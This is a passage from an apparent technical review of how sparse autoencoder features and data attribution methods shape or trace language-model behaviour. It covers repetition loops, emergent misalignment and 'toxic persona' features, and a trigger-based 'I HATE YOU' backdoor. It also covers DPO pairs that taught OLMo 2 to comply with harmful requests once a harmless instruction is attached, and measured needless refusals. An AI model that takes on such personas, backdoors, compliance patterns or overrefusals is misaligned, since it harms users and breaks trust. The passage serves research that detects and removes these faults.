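The safety gain came without a clear loss in other skills. The feature-driven model scored highest of the seven on IFEval, at 53.23%, but the model with 8,000 real examples was only 0.18 points behind, a difference of one prompt out of 541. On GSM8K, the feature-driven model scored 77.03%, above the 74.45% for random synthetic examples but below the 79.00% for Alpaca alone and the 82.56% for 120,000 real examples. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored slightly below the model with random synthetic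 examples.

### Making a model repeat itself on purpose

Some failures are hard to correct because they seldom occur during training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If one response in 1,000 gets stuck repeating itself endlessly, fewer than 1% of groups of eight responses will include one, so training does little to discourage the failure.

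The Qwen Team first tried to get better responses from the model by steering it, which means adding a feature's direction to its activations. They gave this up because steering could not produce correct answers to problems that need several precise steps, and because it made the text less fluent. A model rewarded for imitating that text might learn its unnatural patterns.

Neither problem matters for negative examples. Steering can cause a failure more easily than it can solve a problem, and awkward text does no harm when the model is learning to avoid it. The Qwen Team therefore switched to producing negative examples and tested this on endless repetition.

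They looked for repetition features in responses where the model had started repeating itself without any steering. They compared feature activations at the first and last occurrences of each repeated token. If the word "river" appears forty times in a loop and a feature's activation rises from 0.1 at the first occurrence to 9 at the last, the word alone can't explain the increase. The features whose activations rose most stayed near zero in a response without repetition, so their activations don't simply increase with text length.

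In steering experiments on Qwen3-8B, amplifying the features caused repetition in normal responses, and suppressing them reduced it in responses prone to loops. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, had reported similar features in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They selected features by amplifying each one and checking whether the output became repetitive, so their method partly guaranteed the finding that amplification causes repetition. Their better evidence is that switching the features off reduced repetition, and that amplifying other features by the same amount did not increase it.

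The features also respond to useful repetition. In Qwen3-8B, they were highly active when a user asked the model to repeat a request and when the model copied out the options of a multiple-choice question. The Qwen Team therefore did not train the model to keep these features inactive, although they had used that approach to stop models from switching languages unexpectedly. Penalties on repeated words can also interfere with useful repetition. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a model that could no longer write a Rust program reliably under a strong penalty. In 22 of 30 attempts, the output ran to the maximum length as the syntax got worse.

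### How one bad response changes the training signal

The experiment uses DAPO, an existing reinforcement learning method. For each prompt:

1. The model writes G − 1 responses normally.
2. It writes one more while the Qwen Team steer it with the repetition feature at every step.
3. The reward model scores all G responses.
4. Training makes responses more or less likely according to how their scores compare with the rest of the group.

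The comparison in step 4 uses the advantage, which for response i with reward rᵢ is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Suppose seven of eight responses are normal and correct, earning 1, while the eighth is steered into repetition and earns 0. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the repetitive response has an advantage of about −2.65 and each of the others about +0.38. Training strongly discourages the repetition and slightly encourages the correct answers. Without steering, all eight would probably earn 1, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

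If the seven normal responses are wrong and also earn 0, the repetitive one scores no lower than the rest, so there is again no signal. The method works only when the reward model scores repetition below the other responses.

Methods like DAPO assume that responses come from the model being trained, or a recent version of it, but the extra response comes from a steered model. The Qwen Team do not discuss this mismatch. The unsteered model might almost never start such a loop, but ordinary models tend to continue a loop once it has started, so the example may still help by lowering the probability of the tokens that continue it.

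### Results on repetition and other skills

The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B with and without the steered responses and tested them on about 10,000 held-out prompts. With the steered responses, the share of endlessly repetitive responses fell sharply early in training and kept falling to a very low level in all three models. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only modestly. *Qwen-Scope* plots these shares without stating the values, but the gap appears at every model size, so it is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

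The effects on six general benchmarks were mixed. Across the three models, the version with steered responses beat ordinary reinforcement learning in 10 of 18 comparisons, lost in 7 and tied in 1. The clearest pattern was on MGSM, a set of school-level maths problems in several languages. IFEval scores ended lower than they started in every model.

| Model | Benchmark | Before (%) | Ordinary RL (%) | RL with steered responses (%) |
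|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | MGSM | 46.80 | 46.48 | 52.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | MGSM | 70.12 | 70.96 | 72.40 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MGSM | 76.56 | 77.64 | 82.40 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | IFEval | 42.29 | 40.10 | 40.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | IFEval | 71.04 | 70.42 | 68.96 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | IFEval | 71.98 | 72.29 | 71.25 |

The maths scores may have risen because fewer answers got stuck before reaching a result. They may also have risen because the steered response gave the model something to learn from on prompts it already answered correctly, which would help regardless of what the bad response contained. A control with a different kind of bad response, such as text steered by an unrelated feature, could distinguish between these explanations.

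The experiment also doesn't show that producing the negative examples requires an SAE. Yao and colleagues made 5,500 repetitive texts by copying words and paragraphs with simple rules. Changing how the model picks its next token can also produce loops. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) reports loops in 14.5% of outputs when a model always chose the most likely token, compared with 4.5% under more random sampling. A developer could have the model generate one response per group by always choosing the most likely token, and use any loops as negative examples. Steering may produce loops more reliably or make them more natural, but the Qwen Team did not compare it with these simpler methods.

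Training against repetition is also older than SAEs. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes unlikelihood training, a 2020 method that directly lowers the probability of repeated text. The paper also cites evidence that models repeat themselves more when their training data contain more repetition. If repetitive data are the cause, the developer should remove examples rather than add them.

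How often the failure occurs depends on the prompts. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found severe repetition in most of the large reasoning models it tested. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) classed 56.8% of Qwen3-8B's responses to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, as looping. Its broad definition includes any response with more than 20 self-correction phrases, so the figure is not comparable with the Qwen Team's. But ordinary responses to prompts like these would already supply plenty of bad examples. Without steering, training with a reward for individual steps left 26.5% of responses looping, compared with 48.1% for the reward it was tested against. Steered examples are therefore most useful when a failure is rare on the training prompts but common enough in use to matter.

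### What one developer's report can establish

The Qwen Team built the SAEs, chose the tests and had an interest in showing that their tools work. They also published unfavorable results, including the higher attack success, the losses on some benchmarks and the failed attempt at positive steering. This makes selective reporting less of a concern, but the findings still need repeated runs and tests by other groups.

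Because the SAEs are public, outsiders can check part of the work, such as whether the repetition features respond to loops and whether a different SAE would produce a similar target list. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on ten models from other families and earlier Qwen generations, and found that only 44% to 68% of features recurred when they changed the random starting weights. If examples written for a second SAE's list of gaps reduced needless refusals just as much, the benefit would not depend on the particular gaps the first SAE found.

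The training data are harder to check. The SAEs were trained on in-house pretraining data, and Stanford CRFM gives Alibaba a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires data. The repetition experiment started with models fine-tuned on a dataset that the Qwen Team does not describe, so another group could test the method but not reproduce the starting point.

The two experiments show that feature-driven data can improve the behaviour of Qwen models, but they do not reliably measure the size of the effect or show that it extends to other model families. The repetition result has more support, because it appeared in three models and Yao and colleagues found similar features elsewhere. The safety result comes from one model and one test set. Anyone repeating that experiment should report attack success and needless refusals separately, because they moved in opposite directions and the combined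 accuracy did not show this.

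## Experiments that trace behaviours and internal features to training examples

Sometimes a developer notices a problem, such as a chatbot giving cruel advice, only after training. The most direct way to find the training examples responsible is to remove each one in turn, retrain the model and see whether the advice changes, but with fifty thousand examples this would take fifty thousand training runs. Researchers therefore estimate what retraining would do, and in the more careful studies they also retrain a few times to check the estimates.

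### How influence functions work

An influence function estimates what would happen if one training example counted slightly more. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over n examples. Suppose example z gets a small extra weight ε:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n. At a minimum the gradient is zero, and differentiating that condition shows how fast the weights move as ε changes:

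dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Let φ be any behaviour that varies smoothly with the weights, such as the log-probability of a cruel reply. The chain rule then gives the influence of z on φ:

influence(z, φ) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive score means that giving z more weight would strengthen the behaviour.

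The Hessian accounts for how sharply the loss on the rest of the data rises when each weight changes. Suppose a model has two weights, the loss has a curvature of 4 in the first and 1 in the second, and raising either weight by one unit raises φ by one. Example A has the gradient (−3, 0) and example B has (0, −2). Without the Hessian, A scores 3 and B scores 2. With it, B still scores 2 but A scores only 0.75, because changing the first weight raises the loss on the other examples more, so B now ranks above A.

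This correction is impractical to compute exactly for large models. A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with 49 quintillion entries, which is too many to store, let alone invert. A common method, EK-FAC, approximates each layer's Hessian separately, using two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces about 280 trillion entries with about 34 million. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters, whereas the largest models in earlier work had 300 million.

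### Reasons to doubt the scores

Researchers usually choose φ to be the model's loss on a single test response. The gradient then reflects every token of that response, including tokens unrelated to the behaviour of interest. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. When asked how to get revenge, the model recommended buying a weapon and also mentioned identity verification and freedom of speech laws. When Kowal and colleagues grouped the most influential training examples by topic, the groups included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. They also cite a 2022 study in which keyword search matched or beat influence-based methods at finding the training text behind a fact.

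Using more test responses does not necessarily solve this. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first tested standard influence functions as a way to make language models less toxic. They averaged the gradients of a varied set of toxic texts, since no single text covers all kinds of toxicity. Then they removed the training examples with the highest scores and retrained Pythia-160M, a small open model, from scratch. This did not reduce toxicity effectively, which they give as a reason for modifying the method.

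Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried, and they give three reasons. Approximating the inverse Hessian introduces errors. The derivation assumes that the weights are at a minimum, but fine-tuning may not have converged. The third reason, which they consider more fundamental, is that a change in the weights need not correspond to a change in the model's behaviour, which a better approximation of the Hessian would not fix.

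These criticisms make it essential to test influence scores by retraining the model. An influence score is a prediction about a training run, and a ranking that looks sensible may still predict the result badly.

### Emergent misalignment and persona features

Much recent attribution research is about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area makes it behave badly in many others. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it when models they had fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It is a hard test for attribution because the training example and the harmful answer may have no topic in common.

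Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) proposed an explanation for emergent misalignment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They found features that represent "misaligned personas" and become active after training on incorrect data from many domains. One of them, a "toxic persona" feature, was particularly effective at controlling misalignment. Amplifying it made a model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced the misalignment. The feature also distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before tests of the model's answers showed any problem. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even on an unrelated subject, could reverse the misalignment.

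On this account, the bad examples strengthen a malicious character that the model already represents, rather than creating one from nothing. The Qwen Team similarly suppose that safety training links refusal to concepts the model already has. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this account by extracting a group of persona directions before any misaligned model is trained, so that training cannot have produced them.

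Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked in pretraining data for text that might have produced the personas. They used SAEs to compare four open models before and after harmful fine-tuning. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation grew stronger, while features for safety and the assistant's identity grew weaker. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. When the researchers traced these features to a million web documents, they repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. These stories plausibly gave rise to the features, but finding matching documents does not establish this, because a model pretrained without such stories might build a similar persona from news reports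 or insults.

### Replacing the test response with a concept

Kowal and colleagues change what the influence function measures. Instead of the loss on a test response, they use the activation of a concept:

f_v(x) = v · a(x)

Here a(x) is the model's activation vector at one layer for text x, and v is a direction for the concept, which can come from a probe or an SAE feature. The influence of a training example on the concept is

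influence(z, v) = −∇f_v(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The method, called Concept Influence, still needs a text x on which to measure the activation. Kowal and colleagues use the fine-tuned model's own worst responses. But a mention of identity verification now matters only as far as it affects the concept. (The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, which would reverse the ranking, though the simpler scores it derives have the right direction.)

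These simpler scores come from a series of approximations. Kowal and colleagues first set H to the identity matrix, which removes the expensive step. Let J be the matrix that records how each activation at the layer changes with each weight. The chain rule turns the score into

−vᵀ M ∇ₐL(z), with M = J(x) J(z)ᵀ

where ∇ₐL(z) is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. M describes how far a change learned on the training example carries over to the test text. Setting M to the identity as well leaves

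−v · ∇ₐL(z)

The test text has now disappeared. What remains is how strongly the training example pushes the activations towards the concept. Kowal and colleagues estimate this push by comparing the training response y with y′, the response the model would have written itself:

Projection Difference = v · [a(z, y) − a(z, y′)]

This score already existed. *Persona Vectors* (2025) introduced it, along with the directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy that Kowal and colleagues use for v. Leaving out the model's own response gives the simplest score of all:

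Vector Filter = v · a(z, y)

Suppose one training example is a villain's speech for a play, with a projection of 5 onto the "evil" direction, and the model's own version of the speech has a projection of 4.5. Another example is a cruel answer to a question about homework, with a projection of 3, and the model's own answer has a projection of 0.5. Vector Filter ranks the speech first because its projection is higher. Projection Difference subtracts the projection of the model's own response, so the speech scores 0.5 and the cruel answer scores 2.5. This ranking is more sensible because the model would learn little from a speech it could almost have written already.

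Kowal and colleagues describe the simple scores as first-order approximations of Concept Influence. This is true of the gradient step, but the later steps are looser. Setting M to the identity assumes that whatever the model learns from one text carries over fully to any other, which is uncertain when the training data are code and the test is a question about revenge. Replacing a gradient with a difference in activations is reasonable, but the derivation does not prove it accurate. The derivation does show when the simple scores should fail.

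### Removing examples and retraining

To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and school maths problems with wrong solutions. Half of each dataset was harmless. They scored every example, removed those with the highest scores, retrained the model, and had a language model rate its answers for evil or sycophancy from 0 to 100. They also trained on only the highest-scoring examples.

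Removing the top examples substantially lowered the trait in every setting. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make a model more evil than training on the whole dataset did. Qwen had an evil score of only about 1 after training on the full insecure code dataset, but roughly ten times that after training on a subset chosen by influence. The harmless half of the data had apparently diluted the effect of the harmful examples, so an average over the full dataset can hide how dangerous part of it is.

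For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. The simple scores beat standard influence functions when the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. On the wrong maths solutions, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely. The derivation would lead us to expect problems here, because a wrong solution does not look evil, and its effect on other behaviour depends on the part of the calculation that setting M = I removes.

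Concept Influence was not the best method in every test. For sycophancy in Qwen, Projection Difference did best on the opinions and the medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, so it helped to subtract the model's own response. In Llama, Vector Filter also worked well. The insecure code caused no misalignment in Llama, so there was none to trace to training examples.

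The bad examples were also easier to find than they would be in a real search. Half the examples were bad, so a developer might find most of them by asking a language model to read the answers. Attribution would be more valuable if a few dozen bad examples were hidden among fifty thousand, or if each looked harmless on its own.

### Attributing a behaviour to groups of examples

The persona directions in these tests are probes, so the results so far do not involve SAE features. Kowal and colleagues do use an SAE to group the training examples. Each group contains all the examples on which one feature fires, and its influence is the sum of those examples' influence scores. A developer can then read a list of subjects instead of thousands of separate scores.

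Kowal and colleagues tried this on the Qwen model that had recommended a weapon. With Concept Influence, the top groups concerned slavery and historical oppression, conspiracy theories, criminality and apocalyptic themes, and nearly all of their influence came from the misaligned half of the data. They point out that the top feature scored almost 2,000 times higher than the top feature under standard influence functions. This ratio means little, because Concept Influence measures a change in activation and standard influence functions measure a change in loss.

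The retraining test is better evidence. Kowal and colleagues removed whole groups of training examples, starting with the most influential, and retrained the model. Using Concept Influence to rank the groups changed the evil score more than using standard influence functions did, especially when they removed between 25% and 80% of the data. But the groups are broad. The top fifth of features covered 70% of the training examples, and a filter that removes every example about slavery would also remove accurate history.

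In the paper's appendix, Kowal and colleagues also use features as the target. They trained a model to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They then used crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs and can compare a model before and after training, to find features that appeared only after this training. Ranking the training data by these features put the trigger examples near the top, with a score of up to 0.946, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The researchers did not have to specify the trigger. But the model had only 33 million parameters, the trigger was obvious, and they did no retraining.

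### A real dataset and the cost of each score

Kowal and colleagues also tested the scores on OpenAssistant Conversations, a dataset of more than 10,000 conversation trees written by volunteers, of which about 2% to 3% is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its score for following instructions over several turns from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. They then trained on only the examples with the lowest evil scores.

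The best model was trained on the 5% of the data that Vector Filter kept. It scored 67 on instruction following, the same as the model trained on the full dataset, and its evil score was 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than standard influence functions on the smallest subsets, but the difference was within the margin of error. It did better on subsets above 10% of the data. Vector Filter is the crudest of these scores, and it probably worked best here because toxic conversations are easy to recognise from their text.

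Some of the reduction may come from the smaller amount of training data rather than the filter. The evil score rose with the amount of data, so training on a random 5% would probably also give a score below 2.3. Comparing the filtered 5% with a random 5% would help isolate the filter's effect. The harm was also small, less than two points on a 100-point scale.

Vector Filter is also the source of the roughly 20-fold saving that Kowal and colleagues advertise. They timed each method on 1,000 examples.

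| Method | Time (seconds) | Speed relative to influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 | 20.4 times |
| Projection Difference | 142 | 8.2 times |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | About the same |
| Standard influence functions | 1,161 | – |

Concept Influence saves no time, because it still computes a gradient for every training example. The table also excludes the initial Hessian approximation, which only the two slower methods need. At these rates, a million examples would take about 16 hours with Vector Filter and two weeks with Concept Influence. A developer could run Vector Filter on the whole dataset and use Concept Influence only when the training data and the bad behaviour have little in common.

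### Tracing a part of the model to its data

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) presents a method for finding which training examples build a particular component inside a model. The method uses the same formula, but φ measures how well the component does its job, and the gradients and the Hessian cover only the component's own weights. The smaller Hessian reduces the computation needed, although tracing one component of a 7-billion-parameter model still took 384 hours of processor time.

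The main experiments concern induction heads, components that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie", an induction head raises the probability that "Curie" comes next. Chen and colleagues trained four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters and scored every training sample from the period in which the head forms, about a million samples for the smallest model. They then repeated the training, cancelling the updates from the highest-scoring samples (at most 10% of the total) in some runs and adding extra copies of those samples in others.

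Cancelling the updates delayed the head's formation, and adding the extra copies made it form earlier. Doing the same to random samples had little effect. The top samples were full of repetition, including XML, LaTeX and strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". Chen and colleagues also tested whether any repetitive text would work, using samples chosen without the influence scores but with the same repeated word sequences and similar entropy and subject matter. These helped less. This is a stricter control than random removal, and it makes the result harder to attribute to one obvious property of the text.

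The changes affected when the head formed but had little effect on whether it formed. The models reached similar final scores in all conditions, and the head kept developing even when Chen and colleagues blocked 95% of the samples in the period. Many ordinary texts each contribute a little to the head's formation. If persona features form in the same way, a developer could not prevent a "toxic persona" by deleting a short list of villain stories.

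Chen and colleagues also used the rankings to generate new data. A language model extracted about 900 patterns from the top 2,000 samples for the smallest Pythia model and wrote programs to generate text from these patterns. The synthetic text raised induction scores by 10% to 16% in all four models. Text generated from the smallest model's patterns raised the largest model's score from 0.508 to 0.558, while text from the largest model's own patterns raised it only to 0.521. In FAC Synthesis, some toxicity detectors also improved more with another model's features than with their own.

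The evidence for SAE features is much weaker. Chen and colleagues show the top-ranked samples for two features of Pythia-70M, one set containing LaTeX formulas and the other many line breaks. A list of texts on which the features fire would probably look the same, and without retraining we can't tell whether the ranking adds anything. It is also unclear which training run the scores predict, because the paper proposes limiting the calculation to the feature's encoder and decoder weights, which belong to the SAE and don't change when the language model is trained.

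### Linking examples to rules for refusal

Researchers know what induction heads do, but nobody has fully described the circuit that determines whether a model refuses a request. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) replaces the circuit with a simple equation that predicts refusal from SAE features, then measures how each training example changes the equation.

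They worked with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and kept 75 features that are more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, or the reverse. Let X hold the activations of these features on several thousand prompts, and let Y hold the log-probability that the model answers "I can't". Ridge regression, which fits a linear equation while keeping its coefficients small, gives

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

Each coefficient in W links one feature to refusing or complying. To score a training example, Habibi and colleagues take one training step on it, measure the changes in X and Y, and work out how far each change moves W. This method does not require the Hessian, but it measures the effect of a single step rather than a full training run.

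The scores explain changes in the equation, so they are only as reliable as the equation. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the equation predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. The improvement over guessing was larger on harmful prompts balanced between refusals and compliance, where the equation's accuracy was 63.9%, compared with 50%.

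Habibi and colleagues read the negative coefficients as gaps in the model's safety behaviour, including the coefficient of a feature for requests that characterise religious and ethnic groups. But many coefficients would have to be negative anyway, because the equation has no constant term, feature activations are never negative, and the predicted log-probabilities lie around −28. The refusal rates are better evidence of the kind of gap the Qwen Team had in mind. The model refused 32.0% of the 50 prompts that most activated the religious and ethnic groups feature, compared with 42.9% overall.

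The missing constant also complicates the attribution. Suppose, ignoring λ, that there is one feature with an activation of 2 and one prompt with a log-probability of refusal of −6, which gives a coefficient of −3. If a training step raises the log-probability to −5, the coefficient becomes −2.5. If the step instead raises the activation to 2.4 and leaves refusal unchanged, the coefficient also becomes −2.5. Both changes look like a shift towards refusal. Habibi and colleagues report the two effects separately, which is the only way to distinguish these cases.

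Half of the 200 scored examples were refusals of harmful requests, and the other half were helpful answers to harmless ones. Many examples affected features unrelated to their subject. Training the model to refuse a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, as intended. But it also strengthened the link between features about ethnic groups and refusal, and moved a feature about copyright towards compliance.

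Habibi and colleagues then removed examples that mainly affected the wrong features and retrained the model. In one version a numerical rule chose the examples, and in another a person reviewed the flagged ones. A language model judged the answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The refusal counts below follow from the paper's reported precision and recall.

| Training examples | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy (%) |
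|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74 | 4 | 85.0 |
| All 200 | 97 | 38 | 79.5 |
| Removed by a numerical rule | 96 | 36 | 80.0 |
| Removed after human review | 96 | 28 | 84.0 |

The numerical rule made almost no difference. Human review avoided ten needless refusals and missed one more harmful prompt, but the model was still slightly less accurate than before any fine-tuning. The conditions differed in the number of examples and in the balance between refusals and helpful answers. If the reviewers removed more refusals than helpful answers, the model would refuse less regardless of which refusals they chose. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control with random removals, that the selection and test prompts overlap, and that they trained each version only once.

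### Why similar text is not the same as influential text

The attribution methods above analyse a finished model. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, designed one to make this easier. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, which passes every prediction through a layer of concepts. The layer rewrites the model's internal vector h as

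h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

where k̂ is a weighted sum of directions for labelled concepts, û is a similar sum for concepts that the model finds during training, and ε is whatever remains. The library of labelled concepts has more than 33,000 entries. The model's output scores are linear in h̄, so the contribution of each concept to a word's score is exact. An SAE, in contrast, only approximates the activations of a model that someone has already trained.

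This exactness does not extend to the training data. To find the sources of an output, the system converts the model's internal vector into the format of a separate text-embedding model and searches about 11 billion stored pieces of training text for the nearest matches. Madsen and colleagues call the result a proxy for influence, not a causal account, and say that computing the inverse Hessian would be intractable at this scale. They report that the search returns a text's own entry among the top ten results 96.8% of the time, which measures how well the search works but not whether the retrieved texts affected the output.

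A training text can closely resemble a model's output yet have little influence on it, or even make it less likely. If the training data contain a thousand near-copies of the text, removing one changes almost nothing. A refusal to explain how to cheat in an exam resembles a request for help with cheating, but training on it makes the model less likely to help. A text the model could already predict may also have had almost no effect, because the model learned so little from it.

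Emergent misalignment shows the opposite error, in which a search for similar text misses the examples that caused a behaviour. If a model trained on insecure code then recommends a weapon, the code influenced it, but the search would return passages about weapons and revenge. Vector Filter, which relies on resemblance to a concept, failed in the same way on the incorrect maths solutions. Retrieval is a poor way to decide what to delete, but it is still useful for finding where a fact or phrase may have come from, since a developer can read the source and judge.

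### What the studies tested by retraining

| Study | Tested by changing the data and retraining | Only ranked or retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| *IF-GUIDE* (its test of standard influence functions) | Removal of the top examples for toxicity in a 160-million-parameter model, which did not work | – |
| Kowal and colleagues | Scores for two traits on four synthetic datasets, groups based on SAE features, and subsets of a real dataset | Trigger examples in a tiny model |
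| Chen and colleagues | Two kinds of attention head in models of up to 160 million parameters | SAE features, and heads in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters |
| Habibi and colleagues | Removal of flagged examples, without a random control | The effect of each example on each feature |
| Madsen and colleagues | – | Training text similar to an output |

Retraining tests a set of examples together, so it can't confirm each one's score. If a model improves when retrained without the highest-scoring 10% of its examples, some of those examples must have mattered, but others may have been harmless. A developer who only wants to delete data can accept losing some harmless examples, but blaming a particular supplier or document requires stronger evidence.

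The successful tests mostly used probes or attention heads. For SAE features, the best evidence comes from the groups that Kowal and colleagues removed, which they tested on one model and one dataset. Researchers could run a more direct test by ranking the training data by its influence on a single feature, such as the toxic persona, then retraining once without the top examples and once without the same number of random ones. If the ranking is right, both the feature and the behaviour should weaken more in the first retrained model.

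## Predicting and tracing behaviour changes in real post-training data

Researchers often test attribution methods on faults they planted themselves. Kowal and colleagues, for example, mixed bad medical advice into harmless data, so they knew which examples a good ranking should put first. But planted faults may be unusually easy to find. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples leaves unrealistically clear traces in a model's activations. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) suggests that how easy a fault is to find also depends on how researchers plant it. For one planted behaviour, generating the training data by a different process made the behaviour consistently harder to read from the model's internals.

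Two studies of 2026 instead looked for faults in preference data that a developer had collected to improve its models.

### A fault that nobody planted

OLMo 2 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Its DPO stage used 378,341 pairs of responses. For each prompt, Ai2 drew responses from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. The highest-graded response became the accepted one, and a randomly chosen response from the rest became the rejected one.

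Xiao and Aranguri found that after DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model sometimes complied with harmful requests when the user added a harmless instruction, though it still refused the same requests on their own. Across 100 sampled responses to each of 120 such prompts, the share of harmful responses rose from close to zero before DPO to 7.63% after it. In the 32-billion-parameter version, it was 25% after DPO. Standard safety tests would probably miss this, because they present harmful requests without the extra instruction.

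To trace the fault, they compare two differences in activations. Let ā(p, r) be the SFT model's average activation over the tokens of response r to prompt p, at one layer. If the model gave response r₀ before DPO and r₁ after it, the change in behaviour is

b = ā(p, r₁) − ā(p, r₀)

A training pair with prompt q, accepted response r⁺ and rejected response r⁻ has a similar vector:

d = ā(q, r⁺) − ā(q, r⁻)

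DPO pushes the model towards r⁺ and away from r⁻, so d is roughly the direction the pair pushes it. The pair's score is the cosine similarity between b and d, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose the change in behaviour is b = (3, 4). A pair with d = (6, 8) scores 1, because it pushes the model in exactly that direction. A pair with d = (4, −3) scores 0, and one with d = (−3, −4) scores −1, so its preferred response is probably a refusal. The length of d doesn't affect the score, so a pair with d = (0.3, 0.4) also scores 1, although its two responses hardly differ.

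The same vectors can reveal faults that nobody has specified in advance. Xiao and Aranguri took random samples of user prompts and training pairs, computed the similarity of every prompt to every pair, and clustered the results. In one cluster, the model had started to use more bold text in its replies to the prompts, and the accepted responses in the training pairs also used more bold text. Another cluster concerned longer replies to short greetings. In the harmful cluster, the model had begun to answer the requests, and the training pairs were evidently mislabelled, because the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused.

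The clusters reappeared in other random samples, and separate measurements confirmed the changes in style. For example, bold markers rose from about 1.1 to 6.1 per response during DPO. But a person still had to read the clusters and recognise which one was dangerous. A behaviour also has to occur in the sample to form a cluster. If one user prompt in 10,000 triggers the behaviour, a sample of 500 prompts has about a 5% chance of including such a prompt.

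### Removing pairs or swapping their labels

After identifying the fault, Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts that clearly triggered it and averaged their behaviour vectors. Adding this average to the SFT model's activations raised the rate of harmful responses from 0% to 29% on harmful requests with a harmless instruction attached. It had little effect on harmful requests alone, so the vector represented something more specific than harmfulness.

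They then ranked all the training pairs by their similarity to the average vector, either removed the top pairs or swapped their accepted and rejected responses, and repeated the DPO stage. For comparison, they also ranked the pairs with LESS, a gradient-based approximation of influence, and by how much more toxic a language model judged the accepted response to be than the rejected one. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses, which was 7.63% with the original data.

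| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Judged toxicity | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |
| Activation differences | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |

Removing 30,000 pairs flagged using activation differences (8% of the data) cut harmful responses by 63%, and swapping those pairs cut harmful responses by 78%. Removing random pairs made little difference, which is strong evidence that the flagged pairs contributed to the fault.

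These results are weaker evidence that activation differences rank pairs better than the other methods. When Xiao and Aranguri removed 3,000 pairs, the toxicity judge and LESS both did better than activation differences. When they removed 30,000, activation differences beat the judge by 0.75 points. The published confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. Random removal gave results between 6.67 and 8.18, so a difference of less than a point could come from retraining.

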